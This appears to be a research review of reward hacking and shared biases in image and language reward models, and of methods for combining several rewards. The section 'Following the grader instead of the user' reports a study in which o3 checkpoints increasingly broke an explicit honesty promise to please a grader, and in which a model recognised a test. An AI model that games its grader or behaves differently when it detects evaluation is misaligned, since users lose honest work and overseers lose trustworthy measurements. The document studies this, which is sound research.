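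reward = image vector · (text vector with wanted words − text vector with unwanted words)

If HPS favours glossy images whatever the prompt, that preference raises both scores equally and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. A bias that depends on the added words does not cancel. Shen and colleagues used no KL penalty and trained for only ten minutes on 32 GPUs. They report no reward hacking with HPS, PickScore or CLIP as the underlying scorer.

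This is the best support among these studies for a method that claims to avoid hacking, because people judged the images. But SRPO trained the generator toward realism, and experts trained the annotators to grade realism and detail, among other things. People who like polished, stylised pictures might see less improvement. The held-out scores also did not reflect most of the gain that these annotators saw. ImageReward barely changed and HPS itself did not change, so SRPO would look like a failure on those two scores.

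### When hacking sets in

Scores taken only at the end of training can't show when a generator started to go wrong. In *DiT-Reward*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) used Flow-GRPO, with a KL weight β of 0.01, to tune the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large twice, once on HPSv3 and once on their own reward model, DiT-Reward. DiT-Reward reuses that generator's network and learned from the same mixture of human preferences as HPSv3. Every 60 training steps, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash graded 2,048 images from 1 to 10.

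In the DiT-Reward run, the average training reward rose steadily from −0.94 to 5.06. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 6 between two images for the same prompt predicts that 99.8% of people would choose the higher-scoring one. Scores from the other reward models peaked and then fell while the training reward kept rising. Near step 1,020, artifacts became visible in both runs. Faces and objects turned rigid and frontal, spurious detail accumulated, and the images drifted toward styles that earned high training rewards.

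| Average overall grade | Untuned | Tuned on HPSv3 | Tuned on DiT-Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.29 | 7.18 | 7.41 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.53 | 6.61 | 7.02 |

These averages cover 18 checkpoints up to step 1,080. GPT-5 graded the HPSv3 run lower on average than the untuned model. Only the last two checkpoints are from step 1,020 or later, so the decline probably began well before it was visible in the pictures.

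The two runs also failed differently. Training on HPSv3 increased saturation and contrast, while training on DiT-Reward led to muted colours, faces where none belonged and images that matched the prompt less closely. Since both reward models learned from the same preferences, Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the networks they started from. A second reward model with a different starting network could therefore catch some reward hacking, but it would not catch errors that come from the shared preference data.

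### A longer run with no reported hacking

*dFlowGRPO* (Wan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much longer run that appears to have gone well. The paper extends Flow-GRPO to discrete flow models, which build an image out of tokens and can revise many of them at each step. Wan and colleagues tuned one such model, FUDOKI, on PickScore for 6,300 steps with no KL penalty. PickScore rose from 20.87 to 23.00, and HPSv3, ImageReward, UnifiedReward, the aesthetic score and DeQA also rose. Wan and colleagues saw no evident reward hacking in these measures.

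However, several of the measures are closely related to the training reward. HPSv3, ImageReward and UnifiedReward are also trained to predict what people prefer, and according to Yang and colleagues, the HPSv3 training data includes a sample of the Pick-a-Pic votes used to train PickScore. Results were weaker on DPG-Bench, a less closely related test that uses long, complex prompts. The overall score rose only from 77.95 to 78.77, and the scores for all five categories fell.

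FUDOKI may also have had more room for real improvement. To save computation, Wan and colleagues turned off classifier-free guidance, a standard technique that strengthens an image's match to its prompt. Without it, the untuned model scored 0.61 on GenEval, compared with 0.77 in FUDOKI's original paper, which used guidance. Some of the gain from tuning may have come from making up for the missing guidance.

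A second set of runs used GenEval as the reward and compared training with and without a KL penalty (weight 0.01). Both versions reached 0.93 on GenEval after 3,300 steps, but the one with the penalty scored higher on most of the held-out measures. Wan and colleagues also trained on prompts about 60 kinds of object and tested on 20 others, where the GenEval score rose from 0.560 to 0.772. This is good evidence of generalisation to new objects, though the test used the same automatic checker as the training.

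| Study | Training reward | Length | KL weight | Outside judges | Damage reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | HPS, detector, prompt match | About 3,000 steps | Not stated in the main text | Learned scorers, GPT-4o, inspection of images | Distorted objects under every reward |
| Shen and colleagues, SRPO | HPS v2.1, as a difference | 10 minutes | None | Learned scorers, people | None |
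| Yang and colleagues | HPSv3 or DiT-Reward | At least 1,080 steps | 0.01 | GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash, inspection of images | Visible near step 1,020 |
| Wan and colleagues | PickScore | 6,300 steps | None | Mostly related scorers | None evident |

Neither training length nor the KL penalty alone explains these results. No hacking was reported in the longest run, which had no penalty, while a run with a penalty visibly failed after about a sixth as many steps. Step counts are also a poor measure of how much a generator has changed. Shen and colleagues saw noticeable changes within 30 steps of backpropagation, compared with more than 100 for reinforcement learning. Yang's and Wan's teams both used 384 images per update, which makes their step counts easier to compare, but their generators, rewards and learning settings differ.

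The choice of outside judge probably matters a lot. Hong and colleagues found trade-offs because some of their scorers measured taste and others counted objects. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, people saw a decline that related preference scores did not show. Wan and colleagues' results are encouraging, but without human ratings, the same problem remains possible.

Scoring images one at a time can also fail to detect a loss of variety, since similar images may each score well. In *When Preference Labels Fall Short*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) compared tuned versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and found that reward-based methods achieved higher preference scores but tended to produce more uniform styles. Someone who wants a less common style could get worse results even if every average score improves.

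### Language models in a new domain

With language models, researchers can change the task instead of the scorer. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, tuned two open models on preferences from one domain and tested them in another. The shifts were from summarizing Reddit posts to summarizing news articles, from answering engineering questions to answering cooking questions, and from refusing help with cybercrime to refusing help with violence. For summaries and questions, GPT-5-nano compared each output with a human-written reference answer. In a check on the question-answering task, GPT-5-nano agreed with human annotators 62–80% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other.

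The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B's summaries beat the reference. All tuning used Reddit data. KTO learns from outputs labelled good or bad, ORPO is related to DPO but needs no reference model, and GRPO is the reinforcement-learning method that Flow-GRPO adapts for images.

| Training | Reddit | News |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 16.0% |
| Imitating example summaries | 59.6% | 36.1% |
| Imitation, then KTO | 81.1% | 51.1% |
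| Imitation, then ORPO | 61.0% | 35.3% |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% |

The 30-point gap after KTO is weak evidence of a failure to generalise, because the model had a 29-point gap before any tuning. Comparing each method with imitation alone is more informative. KTO added 21 points on Reddit and 15 on news, so most of its gain carried over. GRPO added only 3 points on Reddit but 23 on news. Someone choosing a method by its Reddit results would have picked KTO, although GRPO did better on news.

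Karouzos and colleagues got their highest news scores, around 80%, by training on a larger model's summaries of news articles as the preferred outputs. This also made the tuned models' outputs much less varied. The rejected output in each training pair was the dataset's reference summary, and the test compared the tuned models' outputs with references of the same kind. Some of the gain may therefore come from training against that style of summary.

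### Following the grader instead of the user

A language model can also learn to do whatever its grader rewards, which *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what users and developers want, such a model behaves like one that follows their wishes. To tell the two apart, researchers have to make the model treat what the grader rewards as different from what users and developers want.

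Stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't work well for measuring whether a model follows the grader, because a capable model may realise it is being tested. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and submitted the code that the user would prefer. Højmark and colleagues instead fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who value honesty, and the other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The difference in behaviour between the copies measures how strongly the model follows the grader.

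They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement-learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one coding task, the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards completion, and 24% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For a late version, the rates were 87% and 9%.

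The pattern also appeared in trivial choices of coding style, such as which of two ways to write a loop. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models generally sided more with the grader over users or developers as training went on. Their behaviour changed much less when the documents described a conflict between two other parties, so the models had not just become more responsive to the documents in general. Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised the average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

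These results raise another problem for cross-reward tests of language models. A held-out grader can expose a model that has overfitted to one grader, but a reward-seeking model might adapt to the new grader too, and score highly on both without doing what its users want. The results don't explain the distorted tennis rackets, because an image generator can hack a reward without representing its grader.

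## Biases that reward models share

In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, two held-out reward models gave tuned images higher scores, but people gave them fewer top grades. The more strongly reward models' errors are correlated, the weaker their agreement is as evidence.

### How many independent judges

Suppose n reward models score outputs on a common scale, their errors all have variance σ², and the average correlation between two models' errors is ρ. If their scores are averaged, the error in the average has variance

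σ² · (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

For independent judges, this would be σ²/n. The panel is therefore worth a smaller number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five reward models whose errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.6 are equivalent to 5/(1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 1.5, independent models. Averaging their scores reduces the typical error by 18%, compared with 55% for five independent models. Adding more models helps little, because the equivalent number of independent models cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is about 1.7 here. If each score is the sum of quality, a shared error and an error specific to each model, as in the previous section, then ρ is the fraction of the error variance that comes from the shared error.

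Measuring shared bias means correlating the reward models' errors rather than their scores, since two perfect reward models would agree completely. Identifying those errors requires an outside standard of quality. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that the scores alone can't reveal a shared error. Using one stronger model as the standard only partly solves the problem, because its own mistakes look like errors shared by the whole panel. Afrin and Shihab suggest using two standards of different kinds, such as an exact checker and a held-out judge.

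Two studies measured how strongly errors correlate among language models acting as judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate logically, and compared their answers with the majority answer of 100 people. The models' errors correlated at 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judges to check labels for online shopping. Their errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, which made the 21 equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges.

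These figures don't apply directly to image reward models, and the 0.6 above is only an illustration. The correlation probably also varies with the prompt. For example, five reward models could make fairly independent mistakes about landscapes and nearly identical ones about faces. Three studies of image reward models identify particular errors that several models share, though they don't estimate ρ.

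### Prompts that ask for unattractive images

*Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested how reward models score images when a prompt asks for something that raters usually mark down. A vision-language model rewrote each of 300 captions of everyday photographs to request unconventional qualities, such as poor lighting or clashing colours. Generators made one image from the original caption and one from the rewritten prompt. Each reward model then scored both images against the rewritten prompt. It was right if it gave the higher score to the image that fitted better, as judged by a large vision-language model whose ratings closely matched people's.

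The table combines these results with a test of faces from *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026). MPS is another reward model trained on human preferences.

| Scorer | Starting network | Chose the image that fitted | Correlation of score with edits for attractiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | None | 96.5% | Not tested |
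| CLIP | None | 91.3% | 0.27 or weaker |
| PickScore | CLIP | 85.1% | 0.64 |
| ImageReward | BLIP | 76.2% | 0.30 |
| MPS | CLIP | 70.6% | 0.49 |
| HPSv2.1 | CLIP | 56.5% | 0.68 |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL | 38.1% | 0.52 |

HPSv3 did worse than chance. CLIP and BLIP, which learned to match images with text but had no preference training, did best. ImageReward started from BLIP and scored 20 points lower, so the problem isn't that these networks can't interpret unusual prompts. But judging by the F1 scores Guo and colleagues report, the image made from the rewritten prompt was the right answer in nearly all pairs, so a scorer that just favored ugly pictures would also have done well. The test shows how strongly a reward model penalizes unconventional images more than how well it follows prompts in general.

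In a narrower test, Guo and colleagues changed only the emotion on a face. They generated happy faces, edited them to look angry, fearful or sad, and had the reward models score both versions against a prompt describing the negative emotion. HPSv3 scored the matching face higher in 19% of pairs for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. BLIP did so in 96%, 79% and 95%.

HPSv3 also did badly on real photographs. Guo and colleagues collected 2,928 photographs with deliberate effects such as blur and grain, and generated a clean image of the same content for each. Although the prompt specified the effect, HPSv3 scored the clean image 5.9 points higher than the photograph on average, on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 15.

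Generators can pick up the same bias. For about 64% of the rewritten prompts, a version of FLUX.1-dev tuned on HPSv2.1 and CLIP made an image that fitted the prompt no better than the one it made from the original caption. A version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium tuned on PickScore did not fail significantly more often than the untuned model, though its images for these prompts looked more conventional by HPSv3's scores. This fits PickScore's better result in the table and suggests that the damage depends on which reward model developers choose.

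### Attractive faces

Mannering and colleagues looked for the features of a face that raise its score. They took 100 photographs of celebrities and used an image-editing model to strengthen or weaken 40 attributes one at a time, including age, hair colour, make-up and a general "attractive" label. The reward models then scored the resulting 16,000 images with the caption "a photo of a face".

Attractiveness had the strongest correlation with scores from PickScore, MPS, HPSv2.1 and HPSv3. It ranked fourth for ImageReward and was not among the five strongest for CLIP or the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor. The edits may also have changed other things, but HPSv3's scores also correlated at 0.35 with attractiveness labels on unedited photographs. The correlations were weaker on ordinary generated faces scored with their own prompts, ranging from 0.07 to 0.35 across four reward models and five generators.

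A bias of this size can affect comparisons between generators. In one example, Stable Diffusion 1.5, released in 2022, was prompted for an attractive face, and GPT-Image-2, released in 2026, for an unattractive one. Four reward models preferred the Stable Diffusion image, even though it had visible defects.

Leaderboards based on human votes may have the same weakness. Mannering and colleagues simulated one using rankings from 47 people. When they matched real photographs of faces with an average attractiveness rating of 34 out of 100 against generated faces averaging 68, the generated faces finished 124 Elo points ahead, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. When the real faces were rated 10 points more attractive, they led by only 12 Elo points. The researchers chose these match-ups to show that a leaderboard could be distorted, so the result doesn't measure how distorted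 any existing leaderboard is.

Optimising for the score can also override the prompt. Mannering and colleagues used ReNO, which raises the reward by adjusting the random noise an image starts from, without changing the generator's weights. They asked the generator PixArt-α for "a photo of an unattractive face" and optimised for HPSv2.1. Attractiveness, as estimated by a separate model on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87.

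### Who appears in the picture

Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, used ReNO to study how optimising for a reward model affects the people depicted. They first searched for starting noise that made a generator show, for example, a Black woman when the prompt asked only for a doctor at work. They then optimised the noise for a reward model and used a classifier to check whether the person's apparent race or gender had changed. The classifier compared each image with photographs of people who had stated their own race and gender.

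Optimising for HPS turned 89.2% of the non-White subjects White, on average, compared with 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP. White subjects nearly always stayed White. When the researchers minimised the reward, non-White subjects were more likely to keep their apparent race.

Some of this shift may come from the generator. The starting noise had been selected to produce people whom the generator rarely shows for these prompts, so almost any change might push the image back toward its usual output. The strength of the optimisation also differed between reward models, so the percentages don't rank them fairly. A second test avoids both problems because it uses no optimisation. Abdel Magid and colleagues had the reward models score sets of existing images that differed mainly in the subject's race and gender. HPS and ImageReward ranked images of White people highest on average, even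 when the prompt used a negative word such as "dishonest".

A cross-reward test would miss this kind of error. A researcher who tuned a model on HPS and checked the result with ImageReward could see both scores rise as the people in the images became less varied.

Other biases differ between reward models. With ImageReward, more than 39% of female subjects became male. But when Mannering and colleagues optimised 300 portraits for HPSv2.1, 61 faces changed from male to female and only 3 changed the other way. The prompts also differed, with one study asking for people at work and the other for faces. Testing a second reward model might reveal a shift like this, but only if researchers checked for changes in gender.

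Abdel Magid and colleagues also measured sexualisation, using prompts for full-body images of people doing ordinary things such as holding a book or eating pizza. Optimising for PickScore raised the share of images that a classifier flagged as not safe for work, by 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male subjects. It also increased exposed skin more for women than for men, and produced the largest overall increases of any reward model tested.

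### Where the biases come from

PickScore, MPS and HPSv2.1 have the attractiveness bias, but CLIP, the network they all started from, shows little sign of it. HPSv3 started from a different network and also has the bias, so the most likely source is the human votes.

In a study by Mannering and colleagues, 47 participants ranked faces in sets of four. They believed that all the faces were generated, but half were real photographs. Even between two real photographs, they tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher. They did this whether the instructions asked about "image fidelity/quality" or "aesthetic preference", but the effect was stronger with the second wording (p = 0.028). Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so their rankings may have influenced those ratings.

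The instructions behind the public reward models differ in a similar way. Users of Pick-a-Pic, the source of PickScore's data, were told to click the image they personally preferred. The instructions for the HPS data mixed personal taste with image quality and match to the prompt. Xu and colleagues asked ImageReward's annotators to rate each image for match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness before ranking. ImageReward has the weakest attractiveness bias of the five, and the bias disappeared when the caption described the face in detail. Mannering and colleagues think the instructions may explain this. That is plausible, but ImageReward also differs in its annotators and starting network.

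Instructions to annotators can't fully explain these biases. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) attributes PickScore's emphasis on looks partly to the open-ended question its annotators were asked, yet PickScore beat ImageReward when prompts asked for unattractive images. ImageReward also showed racial bias despite its more careful procedure.

The choice of raters and the filtering of their votes probably matter more for HPSv3. Ma and colleagues dropped pairs on which annotators disagreed, and accepted only annotators who agreed with a panel of professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. They included only real photographs that an aesthetic predictor ranked in the top 10% of their category. Guo and colleagues add that 89% of the annotators were aged 18 to 40. Each filter makes an unconventional image less likely to appear as a winner in the training data. This could well be why HPSv3 did worst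 on unconventional prompts, but confirming it would require training a version without the filters.

Even without such filters, raters may care more about how an image looks than whether it matches the prompt. Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025), in *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, asked more than 40 AI researchers to compare images on six qualities and overall. Overall ratings followed aesthetics closely but were only weakly related to whether the requested objects were present. College students gave similar ratings on part of the data.

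The reward models may also fit some groups' judgements poorly. In *Anthropogenic Regional Adaptation in Multimodal Vision-Language Model* (2026), ImageReward, HPSv2 and VisionReward agreed with human ratings from a Southeast Asian image dataset in only 38% to 47% of pairs. Tied ratings could account for some of the disagreement, so this is weak evidence of a cultural gap.

The racial bias seems to come partly from the starting network, because CLIP shows some of it without any preference training. Language reward models provide a cleaner test of the starting network's influence. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models built on two families of language models, Llama and Gemma. Each model scored every possible one-word answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based reward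 models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, and Gemma-based ones to words about love and relationships. The difference persisted when the researchers trained both kinds on identical preference data.

Combining reward models built on different pretrained networks can therefore help. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that ensembles of language reward models from separate pretraining runs protected against reward hacking better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Even the separately pretrained ensembles failed when all their members shared an error.

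### Is average taste the job?

One reply to these studies is that a model of average taste is supposed to favour what most people like. Xu and colleagues list departures from "average or mainstream" taste among the problems ImageReward should help fix. Guo and colleagues accept that the reward models do what their developers said they would, but argue that the task is wrong.

The reply is good enough when the user leaves the choice open and the score is used only to predict popularity. If someone asks for a picture of a mountain lake without other details, a conventionally beautiful one is a sensible default. Someone choosing a magazine cover may want to predict which image will be popular.

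It fails when the prompt says what the user wants. Ma and colleagues told their annotators to consider the match to the prompt as well as aesthetics, so a reward model that prefers a happy face when the prompt asks for an angry one is doing its stated job badly. Most people who asked for an angry face would presumably choose the angry one. Guo and colleagues also point out that Google's image generator Nano Banana handles requests for both conventional and deliberately unattractive images well, so a model can follow requests for unattractive images without getting worse at conventional ones.

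Mannering and colleagues reasonably propose that attractiveness should affect a face's score only when the prompt asks for it. They fitted a simple correction that subtracts the part of the score that attractiveness predicts. On faces from Stable Diffusion 3.5, this cut the correlation between attractiveness and HPSv3's score from 0.33 to 0.09. The correction works only for a bias that someone has already identified and can measure.

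The reply is weaker still for race and sexualisation. Annotators chose between whole images, so preferring one doesn't show that they think doctors should be White or that women should wear less. Even if the average annotator did think so, the user asked only for a doctor, and the people who are misrepresented or left out had no say.

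## Combining a fixed set of rewards

Developers can keep several rewards and let each user weight them, instead of choosing one general reward model. A user could put most of the weight on prompt match for an accurate picture, or on aesthetics for a striking one.

### Weighted sums and the Pareto front

The usual way to combine rewards is a weighted sum:

r(w) = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

The weights are zero or more and add up to one. The result is a single reward, so any of the usual tuning methods can optimise it.

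Weights mean little unless the rewards are on a common scale. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, the largest rise in PickScore was about 40 times the largest rise in HPS v2.1, so a reward that weighted the raw scores equally would depend almost entirely on PickScore.

Different weightings of the rewards lead to different trade-offs. One output dominates another if it scores at least as well on every reward and better on at least one. The outputs that no other output dominates make up the Pareto front, where raising one reward means lowering another. Finding the front rules out the dominated outputs, but it doesn't determine which of the remaining trade-offs a given person would want.

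Developers could tune a separate generator for every weighting of the rewards, but the number of weightings grows quickly with the number of rewards. If the weights vary in steps of 0.1, there are 11 weightings of two rewards, 66 of three and 92,378 of ten. *Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that tuning a language model with 7 billion parameters for five weightings took 1,477 GPU hours, or about 295 each. At that rate, 66 weightings would take about 19,500 GPU hours. Researchers have tried at least four ways to avoid tuning a generator for every weighting.

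### Averaging separately tuned models

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, tune one copy of a model on each reward and then average the copies' parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For two rewards, the combined model is:

θ = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of the two tuned copies, and λ sets the balance between them. Changing λ requires no training, and running the combined model takes no more compute than running either copy. Combining ten rewards would take ten tuning runs instead of 92,378.

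Averaging the parameters of two unrelated networks usually produces a useless one, because a network's output doesn't change in proportion to its parameters. Rame and colleagues rely on the copies starting from the same pretrained model and staying close to it. They hypothesize that the averaged model scores at least as well on each reward as the copies do on average.

Rame and colleagues tested this on LLaMA-7B, using two reward models for each text task and four in one experiment on a conversational assistant. For summaries, one reward model judged completeness and the other factual accuracy. The averaged models produced a front close to that of models retrained for each weighting. On a measure of the area between the front and an ideal point, where lower is better, the averaged models scored 0.367 on news summaries and the retrained ones 0.340. On Reddit summaries, the scores were 1.176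 and 1.186. They also combined up to five rewards for image captions, all standard formulas for comparing a caption with human-written ones.

These rewards covered a fairly narrow range of preferences. Outside summarisation, most of the text reward models judged whether an answer was adequate, and differed mainly in how their developers had built them. The theoretical guarantee is also narrow, because it doesn't cover users who care about anything the training rewards leave out. Rame and colleagues prove that some λ is optimal for a user if the averaged models reach the Pareto front and the user's own reward is a weighted sum of the training rewards.

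### Putting target scores in the prompt

Rewards-in-Context trains only one model. Yang and colleagues score every example in a dataset with each reward model, write the scores into the prompt and train the model to reproduce the example. The model learns what responses with different scores look like, so a user can later request, say, high helpfulness and moderate humour.

Ordinary datasets contain few examples that score well on every reward, so in a second stage the model generates new responses with all but one of the target scores set to the maximum. Yang and colleagues discard responses that fall below a threshold on every reward and train the model on the rest.

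A user's weights must then be converted into target scores. With two rewards, the target for any reward with a weight of at least 0.5 is the highest score in its range. Below 0.5, the target falls in proportion to the weight, so weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give a target of the maximum for the first reward and 60% of the way up the range for the second. Setting the targets at 70% and 30% instead gave worse results, probably because those targets are lower than the scores the model can reach.

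The text experiments used six reward models, three for an assistant (harmlessness, helpfulness and humour) and three for summaries (two trained on human preferences and one for faithfulness to the source). Yang and colleagues combined the rewards in pairs, and also combined all three assistant rewards. With two rewards, the full method took 153 GPU hours, compared with 623 for rewarded soups and 1,477 for retraining at five weightings.

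It also achieved better trade-offs than retraining, which is surprising because a model trained directly on a weighting should be the best one for that weighting. Yang and colleagues suggest that the retrained summarisers started from a model that had already lost some of its faithfulness to the source, and that reinforcement learning did not restore it. Matching a retrained model is therefore weak evidence for a method if the retraining went badly.

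The image experiment was much narrower. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 120,000 images with two rewards, the LAION aesthetic score and how well the image file compresses. As the weight on aesthetics rose, the sample images became more detailed and harder to compress. Compressibility is a convenient test because it conflicts with detail. But few people choose a picture for its file size, so the experiment shows that the controls work without showing that they cover differences in taste.

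### Conditioning on wins and losses

DPO learns from one overall preference per pair of images, so it can train the generator in the wrong direction on particular qualities. If a voter chooses image A although B has better colours, training pushes the generator away from B, including its colours. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with a method called MCDPO.

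Each Pick-a-Pic pair has five outcomes, each a win, a loss or a tie. One is the human vote, and the other four come from the LAION aesthetic score, CLIP, HPSv2 and PickScore. The generator receives these outcomes as an extra input during training, so it can learn, for example, that image A won overall but lost to image B on aesthetics. Each pair also appears in reverse, with B as the winner and every outcome flipped. To stop easy dimensions from dominating, training replaces some outcomes with ties at random. Without this step, the generator won on aesthetics for 96.0% of prompts but on CLIP for only 49.2%.

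At generation time, a user requests a win on one or more dimensions. The generator computes each denoising step under both the "win" and "lose" conditions, then moves toward the "win" result and away from the "lose" result. The table shows how often the tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 outscored the original on Pick-a-Pic prompts. Training did not use ImageReward or MPS.

| Requested win | PickScore | Aesthetic | HPSv2 | CLIP | ImageReward | MPS |
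|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 78.1% | 79.0% | 85.1% | 57.6% | 78.4% | 69.9% |
| Aesthetic | 77.3% | 95.8% | 79.1% | 49.3% | 73.1% | 68.8% |
| HPSv2 | 77.0% | 79.5% | 85.6% | 59.0% | 77.8% | 71.1% |
| CLIP | 76.4% | 76.5% | 85.1% | 59.0% | 75.0% | 67.8% |
| All five | 86.2% | 91.8% | 93.4% | 57.6% | 82.9% | 76.7% |

The aesthetic control has a clearly different effect from the others. But requesting a win on PickScore, HPSv2 or CLIP gives almost the same results, with no score differing by more than about 3.5 points, so the four automatic controls may in effect be about two.

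MCDPO's average win rate over the six scorers was 81.1%, against 66.7% for ordinary DPO with the same amount of data. Most of that gain doesn't require the new objective. Ordinary DPO reached 78.7% when trained only on pairs where the five outcomes didn't conflict, although this meant discarding 82% of the data. The new objective matters more when conflicts are unavoidable. On conflicting pairs alone, MCDPO reached 77.0% and ordinary DPO 59.0%.

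Jang and colleagues also tried averaging the parameters of five models, each trained with DPO on one of the five outcomes. The average win rate was 63.8%, slightly below that of ordinary DPO, so the success of rewarded soups on text may not carry over to every image method.

The gains on ImageReward and MPS show that MCDPO did more than overfit to its four automatic scorers. But both are general reward models, and MPS, like PickScore, gives attractive faces higher scores. All these win rates come from automatic scorers, and Jang and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy of such scorers limits how well the method can align a generator.

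### Blending denoising steps

*Diffusion Blend* (Cheng, Doudi and colleagues, 2025) also tunes one model per reward, but it keeps the models separate and averages their outputs at each denoising step.

Cheng and colleagues prove that ideal tuning on a reward r changes each denoising step only by adding a push to the noisy image x, called the control term:

u(x, t) = gradient of log E[exp(r(x₀)/β) | x]

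Here t is the point reached in denoising, x₀ is a finished image, and E is an average over the finished images that the reference model could make from x. Ideal tuning reweights finished images by the factor exp(r/β). The gradient is the change to x that raises the quantity after it fastest, so the control term steers the noisy image toward ones from which the reference model tends to produce high-scoring images.

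If the control terms for two rewards simply added up, a weighted sum would need no new training. They don't, because of the exponential and the logarithm. Cheng and colleagues therefore replace the logarithm of the average exponential with the plain average:

u(x, t) ≈ gradient of E[r(x₀) | x] / β

This version is linear in the reward because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. For the reward w₁r₁ + w₂r₂, it gives w₁u₁ + w₂u₂.

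The approximation works well when the noisy image nearly determines the final score, as it does late in denoising, but it gets worse as β shrinks. Suppose a noisy image has an even chance of ending up with a score of 0 or 1 on each of two independent rewards, and the user weights them equally. With β = 1, the exact control term pushes toward a higher chance of a 1 on the first reward with a strength of 0.49, and the blend of the two separate control terms pushes with a strength of 0.46. With β = 0.1, the strengths are 1.97 and 1.00, so the blend pushes about half as hard as it should. The error disappears when all the weight is on one reward, because the blend then uses just that reward's tuned model.

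The full procedure is:

1. Tune the reference model separately on each reward, using the same β.
2. To make an image, start from random noise.
3. Have every tuned model compute its next step from the same noisy image.
4. Average these steps using the user's weights.
5. Apply the averaged step, add fresh noise, and repeat from step 3 until the image is finished.

Each tuned model's step is the reference model's step plus a control term. Because the weights add up to one, averaging the steps leaves the reference model's part unchanged and blends only the control terms.

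Every added reward requires another tuning run and another network evaluation at each denoising step. Generating an image took 5.5 seconds with the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 11.1 seconds with two rewards. At that rate, ten rewards would take almost a minute. A faster variant picks one tuned model at random for each step, with probabilities equal to the weights. Cheng and colleagues prove that this gives the same distribution of images as the full method in the limit of infinitely small steps. The variant took 5.6 seconds per image.

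The same idea lets users change the KL penalty. Blending a tuned model's step with the reference model's, using weights λ and 1 − λ, approximates tuning with a penalty of β/λ. A λ below 1 keeps the output closer to the reference model, and a λ above 1 moves it further away. This could help with the loss of minority preferences at low β, since a user could ask for more variety without retraining.

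### Comparing Diffusion Blend with retrained models

In their main comparison, Cheng and colleagues used two rewards, ImageReward and an aesthetic scorer called VILA, with β = 0.1. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 25 prompts about coloured objects and tested it on 1,000 similar prompts. The table gives the weighted sum of the two average scores, calculated from their results.

| Weight on ImageReward | Untuned | Retrained | Diffusion Blend | Random variant | Rewarded soup |
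|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.16 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | −0.18 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.23 | −0.08 |
| 0.8 | −0.20 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.14 |

Diffusion Blend achieved more than 90% of the improvement from retraining at all three weightings, and rewarded soups did much worse. Since both methods combined the same tuned models, this is good evidence that averaging steps works better than averaging parameters here. It is less certain that Diffusion Blend would come this close to retraining elsewhere, because the test used 25 simple training prompts. Diffusion Blend also did better than rewarded soups in a test with 550 training prompts, but those results include no retrained models.

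Cheng and colleagues tested up to four rewards, adding compressibility and then PickScore. With equal weights, Diffusion Blend's average gain per reward was 0.46 with two rewards, 0.45 with three and 0.41 with four. For rewarded soups, it fell from 0.14 to 0.07 and then 0.05. Diffusion Blend also did fairly well when compressibility and aesthetics conflicted directly, with an equally weighted score of 0.59 against 0.16 for rewarded soups.

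So the technical problem of serving many weightings from a few tuned models looks largely solved for two to four rewards. But every score in these tests came from a reward used in tuning. The experiments therefore measure how well the method delivers the weighted sum a user asks for, but don't test whether that sum describes what the user wants. Being able to produce many weightings easily also doesn't help users find the right one. Rame and colleagues choose λ by trying many values and keeping the one that scores best on the user's reward, but a real person would have to compare the outputs, and with ten rewards there would be far too many.

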